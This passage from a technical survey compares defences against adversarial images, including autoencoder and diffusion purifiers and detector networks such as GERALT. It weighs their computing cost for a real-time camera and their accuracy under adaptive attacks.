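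The strongest filter settings also reduced the small network's accuracy on harmless images by up to 6.1 percentage points. Filtering lowered the network's confidence on these images as well, which increased the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 percentage points. Each cloud image takes 27.4 milliseconds, so the extra ones add about 2 milliseconds to the average computing time per image. This is more than the small network itself needs and raises the system's total by about 15%, before counting the time for the filter.

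## Diffusion purification: a generative network that cleans each input

An image filter applies a fixed rule to every picture, so it removes real detail along with the perturbation. A network trained on many clean images should separate the two better, because it has learned what pictures normally look like. These purifiers belong to the DNN-based family. The protected model still runs once per image (m = 1 in the cost formula), and nearly all the added computation is C_aux, the computation used by the purifying network. C_aux was a fraction of a classifier pass in the earliest of these defences, but it is tens of thousands of passes in diffusion purification.

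### The forerunners: MagNet, the guided denoiser and Defense-GAN

MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017, uses small autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. Because they train only on clean images, they tend to reproduce clean images well and adversarial ones badly. MagNet flags an image if its reconstruction differs too much from the original. Otherwise, a second autoencoder reconstructs the image, and the classifier receives only this reconstruction, which may no longer contain the perturbation.

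An autoencoder with three convolutional layers, 3×3 filters and 32 channels between the layers needs 11 million MACs for a 32×32 image and 549 million for a 224×224 image, or 13% of a ResNet-50 pass. With one autoencoder for detection and another for purification, the camera's overhead would be about 1.3×. Some of MagNet's detectors also compare the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction, which adds a second classifier pass.

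Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker would not know the exact autoencoders, and proposed choosing them at random from a collection. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence in the same year. They trained their own autoencoders and searched for perturbations that fooled the classifier whichever of these autoencoders was used. The same perturbations also worked against MagNet's autoencoders on nearly every test image, although they were only slightly larger than those that fool an undefended network.

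The high-level representation guided denoiser of Fangzhou Liao and colleagues, which won the defence track of a 2017 competition, uses a larger network called a U-Net. This network shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct connections between stages of the same size. It estimates the perturbation, which the defence then subtracts from the image. The denoiser learns to match the classifier's activations for the clean image instead of its pixels, because small pixel errors can grow from layer to layer.

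The denoiser runs only once per image, but it is a U-Net, and U-Nets do much of their computation at full resolution. A single 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels takes 1.85 billion MACs on a 224×224 image, 45% of a ResNet-50 pass. About five such layers would fit in the camera's 23 spare milliseconds. In 2018, Anish Athalye and Carlini attacked the defence by following the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

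Defense-GAN (2018) replaces the single pass with a search. Its generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image that resembles the training data. For each input x, the defence looks for the vector that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z) to the classifier. The idea is that the generator cannot reproduce the perturbation because it only produces normal-looking images. In a typical setting, the search takes 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass, so this amounts to some 6,000 generator passes per image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* still brought accuracy on MNIST down to 55%.

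More computation did not help on photographs either. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested a similar search on pictures of faces, with a classifier that decides whether the person wears glasses. They used 500 gradient steps instead of the usual 1,000 to save time. Under an attack that combined BPDA and EOT, accuracy was 10.8% with the search, 75.0% with an additional network that estimates z in one pass, and 90.6% with their proposed diffusion model.

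### How DiffPure removes a perturbation

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure, the defence by Nie and colleagues, adds a moderate amount of noise to the received image and then runs only the later part of this process to remove it.

The amount of noise depends on a time t, which runs from 0 (the image itself) to 1 (pure noise). DiffPure goes directly to a chosen time t*:

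x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε, with α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

Here x_a is the received image, ε is random noise with standard deviation 1, and β(s) is the rate at which the process adds noise. In the usual schedule, β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. For ImageNet, DiffPure uses t* = 0.15, which gives α = 0.79. This reduces the image's contrast to 89% of the original and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.46 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. If the image is rescaled to its original contrast and to pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26. That is about 16 times the largest change an attacker can make to each value under a limit of 4/255, or 0.016.

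DiffPure then moves back from t* to 0 in small steps of length Δt:

x ← x + ½β(t) · [x + 2s(x, t)] · Δt + √(β(t)Δt) · z

The diffusion network computes the score, s(x, t), which points in the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. The last term adds a little fresh noise z at every step. With Δt = 0.001, going from t = 0.15 to t = 0 takes 150 steps, each requiring a full pass through the diffusion network.

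The perturbation can disappear along with the noise because the network cannot directly distinguish them. It fills in the lost detail with whatever is typical of clean images. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as t grows, but not that they are close enough at t* = 0.15. The perturbation is faint in each pixel, but the attacker coordinates it across nearly 200,000 values. A network that combines many pixels can average out independent noise, so part of the perturbation may still have an effect.

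A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

where ε_a is the perturbation, γ is half the integral of β up to t*, and C_δ and C_s are constants. The last two terms grow with t*, because more noise destroys more of the original picture. The first term is the full size of the perturbation, whatever t* is. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep t* small, but it does not guarantee that purification removes anything.

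Nie and colleagues chose t* by experiment. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on harmless images fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. They settled on 0.1 for changes of up to 8/255 per value on CIFAR-10, and on 0.4 to 0.5 for changes of up to 16/255 per value on the faces.

The defence's robustness also depends partly on the fresh noise added in each step. Replacing the random steps with a deterministic version reduced accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 39.9%, although accuracy on harmless images rose slightly.

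### The cost of 150 passes

For ImageNet, DiffPure uses Guided Diffusion, a network that OpenAI released in 2021 for images of 256×256 pixels. According to William Peebles and Saining Xie's *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), one pass through a network of this design takes about 1,120 billion MACs. The cost of purification is the number of steps times the cost of a pass:

C_aux = 150 × 1,120 billion = 168 trillion MACs

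This is as much arithmetic as 41,000 ResNet-50 passes.

On an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, Nie and colleagues measured the following times for one ImageNet image:

| t* | Steps | Seconds per image | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no purification) | 0 | 0.062 | 1× |
| 0.05 | 50 | 5.58 | 90× |
| 0.10 | 100 | 11.13 | 179× |
| 0.15 | 150 | 17.14 | 276× |

The time rises in proportion to the number of steps, as expected, but the measured overhead of 276× is far below 41,000×, mainly because ResNet-50 uses the GPU very poorly. A V100 could do the arithmetic for one image in less than a millisecond, yet the measured pass took 62 milliseconds. With a single small image, the GPU spends most of its time starting operations and waiting, whereas the diffusion network's layers are large enough to keep it busy. The 276× therefore reflects the slow baseline more than the computation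 the defence requires.

For the camera, the operation count gives the better estimate. An accelerator that runs ResNet-50 in 10 milliseconds would need about 410 seconds to purify one frame at the same arithmetic speed. If the camera sent its frames to a data centre instead, keeping up with 30 frames a second would take 515 V100s. Each label would still arrive 17 seconds late, because each purification step depends on the result of the previous one.

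Newer hardware helps only somewhat. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) timed DiffPure at 4.13 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100, using 100 steps. At that speed, the camera would need 124 of these GPUs.

Memory is a smaller problem, at least in a data centre. Guided Diffusion has about 550 million weights, which take up 2.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. It is more than 20 times the size of ResNet-50 but fits easily on one large GPU. On a small accelerator that fetches its weights from DRAM at 10 gigabytes a second, fetching them for 150 steps would alone take 33 seconds. Nie and colleagues list the long running time as a major limitation and call the method unsuitable for real-time tasks.

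### Robust accuracy, as published and as re-measured

In the original tests, DiffPure seemed to justify some of this computation. It classified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same size reached 65.2%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 and ResNet-50 as the classifier, the figures were 40.9% for DiffPure and 37.9% for adversarial training.

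DiffPure also did better against unfamiliar attacks. A network trained against changes in pixel values got 4.8% of CIFAR-10 images right when the attacker shifted pixels slightly to the side instead. DiffPure, which does not train on attacks, got 55.0% right.

A year later, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the result depended heavily on how the attacker computed the gradient. They measured DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under several versions of the attack:

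| Attack | How it treats the purifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Ignores it when computing gradients | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened purifier | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT | Shortened purifier | 46.8% |

The attacks differ because computing an exact gradient through the purifier takes a lot of memory. The ordinary method stores the intermediate values of every denoising step until the backward pass. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes, even with CIFAR-10's tiny images, while DiffPure uses 100 steps on that dataset.

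BPDA avoids the problem by leaving the purifier out of the backward pass, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains. This works for rounding, but a diffusion model regenerates much of the fine detail, and the attack's gradient doesn't account for those changes.

Nie and colleagues recognised this weakness and used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the intermediate values instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice the solver makes small errors at each step. They tested the method on a simple example with a known answer, where the errors shrank with the step size. The 28-point gap between the two PGD results suggests that this test was too easy.

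Lee and Kim instead compute the gradient through a shortened purifier. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few long steps, so the attacker computes an exact gradient through, say, five steps and uses it against the full defence. This gradient is for a slightly different purifier, but it was much more useful to the attacker than the adjoint gradient. The same technique reduced the accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, from 75.6% to 24.1%. GDMP steers each step towards the received image to preserve its content, which also tends to restore the perturbation. Without this steering, its accuracy was 38.4%.

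In Lee and Kim's tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.0% accuracy under PGD, 19 points more than DiffPure, and its inference overhead is 1×. On ImageNet, the two were about equal under attack, with 39.1% for adversarial training and 38.7% for DiffPure, but DiffPure was more accurate on harmless images, at 71.5% compared with 63.9%.

Nie and colleagues also reported that purification made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite with the stronger attack. The robustness of one such classifier dropped from 69.0% to 58.2% when they put a diffusion purifier in front of it.

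### Why strong attacks were rare

Time is as much of an obstacle as memory. Lee and Kim's attack on CIFAR-10 takes 200 steps and averages the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step, which requires 4,000 gradients per image. With DiffPure's full 100 steps, one purification takes 10.6 seconds on a V100, and a gradient takes about three times as long. At that rate, the attack would take 35 hours per image, or two years of GPU time for the usual test set of 512 images. Processing images in batches would shorten the attack, and using a five-step purifier reduces the time by a factor of 20.

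On ImageNet, where each pass takes far more compute, the re-evaluation used 20 attack steps instead of 200. DiffPure lost only about two points there, compared with 24 on CIFAR-10. The weaker attack may be part of the reason, so the ImageNet figures probably still overstate DiffPure's robustness.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports two attacks on a diffusion purifier. The first used a substitute for the purifier's gradient that was quick to compute, and accuracy stayed at 69%. The second ran for two days on two A100 GPUs against 64 correctly classified images, or 1.5 GPU-hours per image, after which the classifier got only 28.1% of them right on average. A researcher has to attack hundreds of images to get a reliable average, while an attacker may need only one. The heavy computation the defence requires therefore delayed good evaluations without offering much protection against a patient attacker.

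Researchers have since found ways to fit longer chains into memory. *ADBM* (2024) uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the others during the backward pass. *DiffAttack* (2023) computes the gradient one segment at a time. It also pushes the intermediate images away from their normal path, which gives the attack a useful signal from the middle of the chain as well as from the final label.

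Another weakness in the early tests concerns randomness. Most evaluations purify each adversarial image once and count the defence as successful if the label is right. But DiffPure gives a different result each time, and an attacker can often submit the same image again. If an image gets through with probability p, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An adversarial image that gets past the defence only 10% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. A camera filming an altered sign at 30 frames per second produces that many attempts every second, provided that the defence can process every frame.

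*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that single tests understate this risk. It also finds that EOT can be a poor attack on diffusion purifiers, because gradients from different random runs may conflict and their average may help with none of them. Its attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) shows mathematically that an attack with correct gradients affects the diffusion model more than the classifier, so the purifier produces an image of the wrong class. After allowing for randomness and repeated submissions, the paper concludes that the defence "collapses".

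### Fewer steps

More steps can still improve robustness somewhat. Lee and Kim proposed a defence that purifies each image eight times in a row, adding little noise in the first rounds and more in the last. On ImageNet it took 620 steps and reached 42.2% accuracy under attack, 3.4 percentage points more than DiffPure. Nguyen and colleagues measured its running time at 47 seconds per image on an H100.

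Recent designs go in the other direction. The following table compares them, with the camera's overhead calculated from the published purification times:

| Purifier | Steps | Seconds per image | Overhead for the camera | ImageNet accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-round purification | 620 | 46.98 | 4,700× | 42.2% (PGD with EOT) |
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 | 414× | 38.7% (PGD with EOT) |
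| NADD | 29 | 1.08 | 109× | 44.2% (AutoAttack) |
| DBLP | few | 0.2 | 21× | 74.8% (AutoAttack) |
| OSCP | 1 | 0.1 | 11× | 74.2% |

NADD, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, uses a newer type of diffusion model that needs only 29 steps. It adds much more noise than DiffPure, so it pulls the early denoising steps towards a point near the received image to keep the picture recognisable. This point lies in a random direction from the image, far enough away to avoid bringing the perturbation back but close enough to preserve the content. The pull also has to stop before the end to keep the perturbation from returning. When it continued to the last step, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero.

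With so few steps, the attack can use full gradients through the real purifier. Under PGD with EOT on CIFAR-10, NADD reached 59.5%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure and 66.0% for adversarial training. NADD's two-point lead on ImageNet, with a record 44.2%, may not be real. Nguyen and colleagues measured it with AutoAttack but compared it with results from Lee and Kim's PGD tests, and on CIFAR-10 NADD scored 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. They leave to future work attacks designed specifically against the pull and the extra noise.

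An H100 draws up to 700 watts. To purify 30 frames a second with NADD, the camera's operator would need 33 H100s, together drawing up to 23 kilowatts, and each label would still arrive more than a second after its frame.

OSCP and DBLP come closer to the camera's time limit. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) introduced OSCP, which purifies an image in one step. DBLP is the work of Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*. Both use consistency distillation, in which an existing diffusion model serves as the teacher for a faster one. The new model f learns to jump from any point on the denoising path straight to its end, so that

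f(x_t, t) = f(x_t′, t′)

for any two times t and t′ on the same path. Both methods start from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a well-known image generator. It first compresses the image into a smaller representation and removes the noise there, which makes each step cheaper.

An ordinary consistency model learns to remove random noise, so both methods also add adversarial perturbations during training. Huang and colleagues create these perturbations by attacking a ResNet-50, and the model learns a path from the perturbed image to the clean one. To preserve detail, DBLP also guides the model with outlines extracted from several blurred versions of the image. The outlines raised accuracy under attack from 74.2% to 75.6% in one test and brought the purified images closer to the originals.

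Even these methods are too slow for the camera, which has 23 milliseconds left per frame. OSCP would have to run more than four times faster and DBLP almost nine times faster, even on the hardware used to time them, which is probably much more powerful than a camera's. Published times also vary widely. Huang and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds for OSCP, eight times its published figure, and 53 seconds for DiffPure, compared with 17 seconds in the original paper. Reducing the number of steps also does not make the network smaller. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million weights in its denoising network alone, over 30 times as many as ResNet-50.

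DBLP's accuracy of about 74% would be a large advance if it held up under the attacks that reduced DiffPure to 39%, but there are reasons to doubt that it would. DBLP classified 78.0% of harmless images correctly, so AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by only about three points. DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet also dropped little when the attacker ignored the purifier, to 67.0%, less than a point below its accuracy on harmless images. It fell to 40.9% when the attack included the purifier.

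Huang and colleagues do not say in their main text whether AutoAttack computed its gradients through the purifier. The tests of OSCP used a fixed random seed and the standard version of AutoAttack, which is meant mainly for defences without randomness.

Huang and colleagues ran one attack that involves a diffusion model, Diff-PGD, with changes of up to 8/255. DBLP kept 63.0% accuracy, OSCP 59.0% and DiffPure 53.8%. But in Lee and Kim's tests DiffPure kept only 38.7%, even though the attacker's changes could be only half as large. Diff-PGD must therefore be a much weaker attack than Lee and Kim's. The Diff-PGD results may show which purifier is best, but not how well any of them would withstand a strong attacker.

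Testing these purifiers thoroughly should be feasible. The gradient through a single step fits into memory without approximations, and at 0.1 seconds per purification, computing 4,000 gradients would take about 20 minutes per image.

Adaptive testing remains uneven in newer work. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies purifiers for web pages that AI agents read as images. Its adaptive attack covered 60 pages for JPEG compression and other defences, but only 20 for two further purifiers, including the diffusion method with sample-specific noise. Accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did.

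## GERALT: a small detector network that shares its features with the classifier

A detector only has to classify an image as adversarial or not, so it can be much smaller than a diffusion purifier, especially if it reuses features that another network has already computed. Most detectors of this kind use the classifier's features. In GERALT, a design from the University of Florida, small networks process the image first, and the classifier uses their features instead of running its own early layers.

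### The detector subnetwork

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to an intermediate layer of a trained classifier. The detector takes the layer's activations as input and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. To train it, they froze the classifier's weights, made an adversarial version of every training image and trained the detector to distinguish the original images from the adversarial ones.

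One GERALT detector protects VGG16, an older 16-layer classifier. Its input is the 512 channels of 14×14 values from VGG16's fourth pooling step, and it consists mainly of five convolutional layers with 196 channels each. The first layer takes 177 million MACs. The other four work on 7×7 values and take 17 million each. The total of 245 million is 1.6% of VGG16's 15.5 billion, and the detector's 2.3 million weights are 1.7% of VGG16's 138 million. However, VGG16 has done 90% of its arithmetic before the detector can start, so stopping the classifier when the detector flags an input would save little computation.

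Metzen and colleagues tested this detector on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, half of them adversarial. It classified at least 85% of them correctly in every attack setting but one, where it did no better than guessing. Its accuracy depended heavily on which attack it was trained on. A detector trained on the fast gradient sign method scored 89% on that attack but only 61% on one version of DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks.

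On CIFAR-10, they also tried an attacker who knows the detector. Each step of this attack moves the image by

α · [(1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det)],

where J_cls is the classifier's error, J_det is the detector's error, α is the step size and σ sets the balance between the two goals. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4 and changes of at most 1/255 per value, the classifier got less than 30% of images right and the detector was close to guessing. Metzen and colleagues then trained the detector on fresh attacks of this kind, which raised its accuracy to more than 70% for every σ.

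### Carlini and Wagner's tests

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they examined, including this one. On CIFAR-10, the detector subnetwork caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Their own stronger attack ignored the detector, yet the best version they could train caught only 81% of its examples, with a false-positive rate of 28%. At that rate, the camera would raise about 30,000 false alarms an hour.

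For the adaptive attack, they treated the classifier and the detector as a single network with one more class, "adversarial". The score of this class is

(Z_D + 1) · max_i Z_i,

where Z_i are the classifier's raw scores for the ordinary classes and Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive if it flags the image. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If Z_D is 0.5, the additional class scores 12 and wins. If Z_D is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. Any standard attack that makes this combined network choose a wrong ordinary class therefore fools the classifier and the detector together. The attack defeated the detector completely. The average perturbation had to be 34% larger than for the undefended classifier, but people still could not see it.

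The attacker does not need the detector's weights. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on different halves of the MNIST data and attacked one of them. The other detector missed 84% of the resulting examples, and 98% when the perturbations were 28% larger.

### Where the second network runs

The simplest option is to run the detector on the same accelerator as the classifier. If the detector were ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50 that needs 1.8 billion MACs per image, this would add about 4.4 milliseconds to each camera frame.

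A detector that reads the raw image can run on a second accelerator instead, and it can be very small. *RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector with three convolutional layers and 12 kilobytes of weights, designed for devices that send their images to a classifier in the cloud. Training makes the average size of each layer's outputs small for harmless images and large for adversarial ones. If the average after the first or second layer is clear enough, the detector stops there, which cuts its energy use by 66%. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, the detector processes a 32×32 image in 0.3 to 1.3 milliseconds. On a 224×224 image, the same layers would need about 300 million MACs, or 7% of a ResNet-50 pass, if they all kept the full resolution.

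RobustEdge reached an AUC of at least 0.96 against most gradient attacks on CIFAR-100, but only 0.8 against AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. On a harder set with 200 classes, its AUC against these two attacks was about 0.7. The attacks used the classifier's gradients and were not designed to evade the detector.

The third option is to attach the detector to the classifier. According to Moitra and colleagues, the detector subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues uses 64 times as much energy as RobustEdge. This figure includes the classifier layers that feed the detector, which is fair if the classifier runs in the cloud and the detector has to run on the device. But the camera already runs ResNet-50, so only the detector's own layers add to its energy use.

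Attaching the detector to the classifier also makes maintenance harder. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that a new classifier may change the number and distribution of the values the detector receives. Updating the classifier may therefore require a new detector.

### How GERALT passes features to the classifier

*GERALT* (Chen and Ray, 2023) applies feature sharing to feature squeezing, which normally runs the classifier several times on each image. It detects adversarial examples with three copies of a small network, presumably one for the original image and one for each of two filtered copies. The large classifier then runs only its later layers, starting from features the small network has computed.

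The connection point consists of the layer in the small network that supplies the features and the classifier layer that receives them. These layers rarely have matching dimensions. They may differ in the number of channels, so Chen and Ray tried only pairs with the same number. Their feature maps may also differ in height and width, which can be fixed either by resizing the maps on their way to the classifier or by restructuring the small network to produce maps of the right size.

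Accelerators often store layer outputs in ping-pong buffers. One half of the buffer holds the current layer's input while the other fills with its output, and then they swap roles. Later layers would therefore soon overwrite the shared features. To prevent this, GERALT adds a reuse buffer, which keeps the features from the connection point on the chip until the classifier has read them.

This buffer lets the networks work as a pipeline. While the classifier's remaining layers process one image from the reuse buffer, the small networks can finish their own layers and start on the next image. Both stages should take equally long to avoid idle time. Chen and Ray gave 63 of GERALT's 64 groups of processing elements to detection and one to classification, so nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes to the defence.

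### The traffic-sign experiment

Chen and Ray tested GERALT on 51,839 images of traffic signs in 43 classes. AlexNet was the classifier, and SqueezeNet, a network with about a fiftieth of AlexNet's weights, was the detector. They measured the accuracy of the joined network for 18 combinations, including these:

| SqueezeNet layer | AlexNet layer | Method | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
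| None (AlexNet alone) | – | – | 93.63% |
| pool2 | relu5 | Resizing | 32.57% |
| fire4 | relu5 | Resizing | 76.57% |
| fire4 | relu5 | Restructuring | 87.43% |
| pool2 | conv5 | Restructuring | 94.23% |
| fire5 | conv5 | Restructuring | 94.70% |

Here conv5 is AlexNet's last convolutional layer, relu5 is the activation step after it, and the "fire" layers are SqueezeNet's building blocks. Resizing lowered accuracy by at least 17 points. The source layer mattered more than the destination, as features from pool2 gave 32.57% accuracy wherever they entered AlexNet. Restructuring worked much better, and the best combination exceeded AlexNet alone by one point, though that gain may be chance. Of the 18 accuracies, 15 are multiples of 1/175, which suggests that the test set for those settings was small.

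In the best combination, AlexNet runs only conv5 and its fully connected layers, about 18% of its usual 724 million MACs. But although SqueezeNet needs little memory, its original version takes about 820 million MACs, more than all of AlexNet. A later version takes about 350 million. The skipped layers also contain only 3% of AlexNet's weights, because nearly all the weights are in the fully connected layers.

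Chen and Ray built GERALT on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that can be reconfigured after manufacture. It ran about three times as fast as two baselines, an Eyeriss-style accelerator and another conventional design. The baselines also ran a defence, either as three passes through the full classifier or with the small networks but without feature sharing. The speedup is therefore relative to other defended systems and doesn't show how much time the defence adds to an undefended AlexNet. If it is relative to the three full passes, GERALT would take about as long as one undefended pass.

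A second experiment is closer to the camera. ResNet-50 alone classified 96.05% of the signs correctly. When it received features from the first stage of ResNet-18 and started at its own fourth stage, accuracy was 96.37%. The skipped stages normally take 1.8 billion MACs, as many as an entire ResNet-18 pass, so a single ResNet-18 detector would add almost no arithmetic. The following estimates are for three small networks, as in GERALT, and ignore any changes in their structure:

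| Arrangement | MACs per image | Overhead | Time for the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-50 passes | 12.3 billion | 3× | 30 ms |
| Three ResNet-18 passes, complete ResNet-50 | 9.5 billion | 2.3× | 23 ms |
| Three ResNet-18 passes, ResNet-50 from stage four | 7.7 billion | 1.9× | 19 ms |

Most of the saving comes from using a smaller network for detection, and feature sharing saves the remaining four milliseconds. Sharing does little to reduce memory traffic, because the skipped stages contain only 6% of ResNet-50's weights. An accelerator that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need 14.3 milliseconds to fetch the weights of the joined networks, compared with 10.2 milliseconds for ResNet-50 alone.

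The evidence that GERALT protects a classifier is weaker than the evidence that it is fast. GERALT detected 94.8% of adversarial examples, half a percentage point more than ordinary feature squeezing. But Chen and Ray give no false-positive rate, and a detector can catch any share of attacks if it also flags enough harmless images. All the adversarial examples came from DeepFool, whose small changes are the easiest kind for image filters to remove. Chen and Ray did not test an adaptive attack, and their largest network was ResNet-50 with 43 classes.

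### Can one perturbation fool both networks?

Shared layers could make an attack easier, because the attacker might fool the detector and the classifier with one change to the shared features instead of having to fool each separately. For example, a perturbation might make a stop sign's features at the connection point resemble those of an ordinary speed-limit sign. The later layers of both networks would then receive features that look harmless but belong to the wrong class.

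Carlini and Wagner also evaded a separate detector network, which reads the image itself and shares nothing with the classifier. On CIFAR-10, fooling both networks took perturbations less than 5% larger than fooling the classifier alone. The increase was 34% for the attached detector, which shares layers with the classifier, so the attached detector was harder to evade in this comparison.

*A Few Large Shifts* measured the conflict between the attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Its detector uses small networks to reconstruct intermediate activations from the classifier's last hidden layer, and treats a poor reconstruction in a few layers as a sign of attack. For 1,000 adversarial examples, the paper compared the gradient that increases the classifier's error with the gradient that lowers the detection score. The median cosine between them was −0.76, where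 −1 means exactly opposite directions, and it was negative for 99.8% of the images. A small step towards one goal therefore usually works against the other.

The conflict makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. The full detector also checks how the output reacts to slightly altered images. Under an attack on this full detector with changes of up to 8/255, the system held up on only 21 to 23% of the images that the classifier originally classified correctly, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

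Another possible weakness is that GERALT tests whether the small networks' predictions are stable under filtering, but takes the final label from AlexNet's later layers. Ordinary feature squeezing tests the classifier's own prediction. An attacker could look for a perturbation that misleads the later layers while the small networks still recognise the stop sign in every copy. Comparing AlexNet's label with the small network's would take almost no extra computation, but an adaptive attacker would then target both labels.

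An attacker can also exploit features that leave the chip. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies a system in which a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server. An attacker who intercepts the features can replace them with adversarial ones, and the attack works better when the network is split at a deeper layer. GERALT's reuse buffer is on the chip, so an attacker would need access to the hardware to replace the features there.

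### Placing the detector by noise sensitivity

Metzen and colleagues found the best place for their detector by trial and error. Rachel Sterneck, Abhishek Moitra and Priyadarshini Panda proposed a measurement instead in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*. For each layer l, they compute

ANS_l = √((a_adv − a)²),

where a and a_adv are the layer's activations for a clean image and its adversarial version. A high value means that the attack changes this layer strongly. In VGG19, they attached the detector after layer 7, and in ResNet-18 after layer 5. The detector has two fully connected layers and works with 1-bit numbers, while the classifier uses 12-bit numbers. If the detector flags an image, the classifier skips its remaining layers.

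They estimated the energy use for a 45-nanometre chip that can adjust its precision. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results relative to an undefended network were:

| Share of adversarial images | Arithmetic energy | Memory energy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01× | 1.14× | 1.05× |
| 1% | 0.99× | 1.13× | 1.04× |
| 99% | 0.32× | 0.18× | 0.28× |

By interpolation, the defended network uses less energy than the undefended one once about 7% of images are adversarial. A camera that sees almost only harmless images would use about 5% more energy. The estimates assume the detector never makes a mistake. The formula for memory accesses also leaves out the number of output channels, so it greatly undercounts the weights of a convolutional layer.

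The chip's precision modes affect energy use more than the detector does. One mode splits a 16-bit multiplier into two 8-bit or four 4-bit units and lowers the clock speed and voltage. In this mode, the undefended ResNet-18 used 43% less energy for arithmetic than in the standard mode.

The detector was nearly perfect against attacks designed without regard to it. Its AUC fell to zero in several tests in which the attacker also changed the activations before the detector read them, which few real attackers could do. Training on such attacks restored high scores in most settings. In a simpler test on CIFAR-100, adversarial examples made with a different network gave AUCs between 0 and 0.36, and the detector flagged nearly every harmless image. With early exit, these false alarms would stop the classifier on almost every frame.

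### Checking selected layers in software

Special hardware is expensive and hard to adapt to new classifiers, so Joo, Kim and Kim (2022), in *Software-based Adversarial Attack Detection System for Embedded Systems*, used an ordinary Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for robots and vehicles. They started from an existing method that checks every hidden layer. It is a hybrid defence because it uses one-class support vector machines to learn which activations are normal, with one for each layer and one for each pair of neighbouring layers.

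Checking every layer takes a lot of memory. A network with 50 hidden layers needs 149 additional models, and the method used more than 18 gigabytes of memory with MobileNet. Joo and colleagues found that some layers revealed nearly all the adversarial examples and others almost none. For MobileNet, checking one layer was enough, which reduced peak memory use by 84%, to roughly 3 gigabytes, but the reduction for AlexNet was only 11%.

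Joo and colleagues also replaced separate processes with threads in a single process, so that the GPU could run several checks alongside the classifier. Compared with a slower version of the same defence, this cut the total time by 92 to 95% across four networks, and the wait between the label and the detector's result by 97 to 99.6%. They tested protection on only 100 adversarial examples, all from the fast gradient sign method. They chose the layers by how well those layers detected such examples, so other attacks may require different layers.

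### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent designs still use the classifier's own features. *A Few Large Shifts* adds 2.59 million weights to a CIFAR-10 classifier, about 1.5 times as many as the classifier itself has. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) attaches auxiliary networks that group intermediate features more clearly by class. Combined with an older detector on ResNet-50, these networks reached F1 scores (which reflect both missed attacks and false alarms) of 77 to 89% for four attacks at 16/255.

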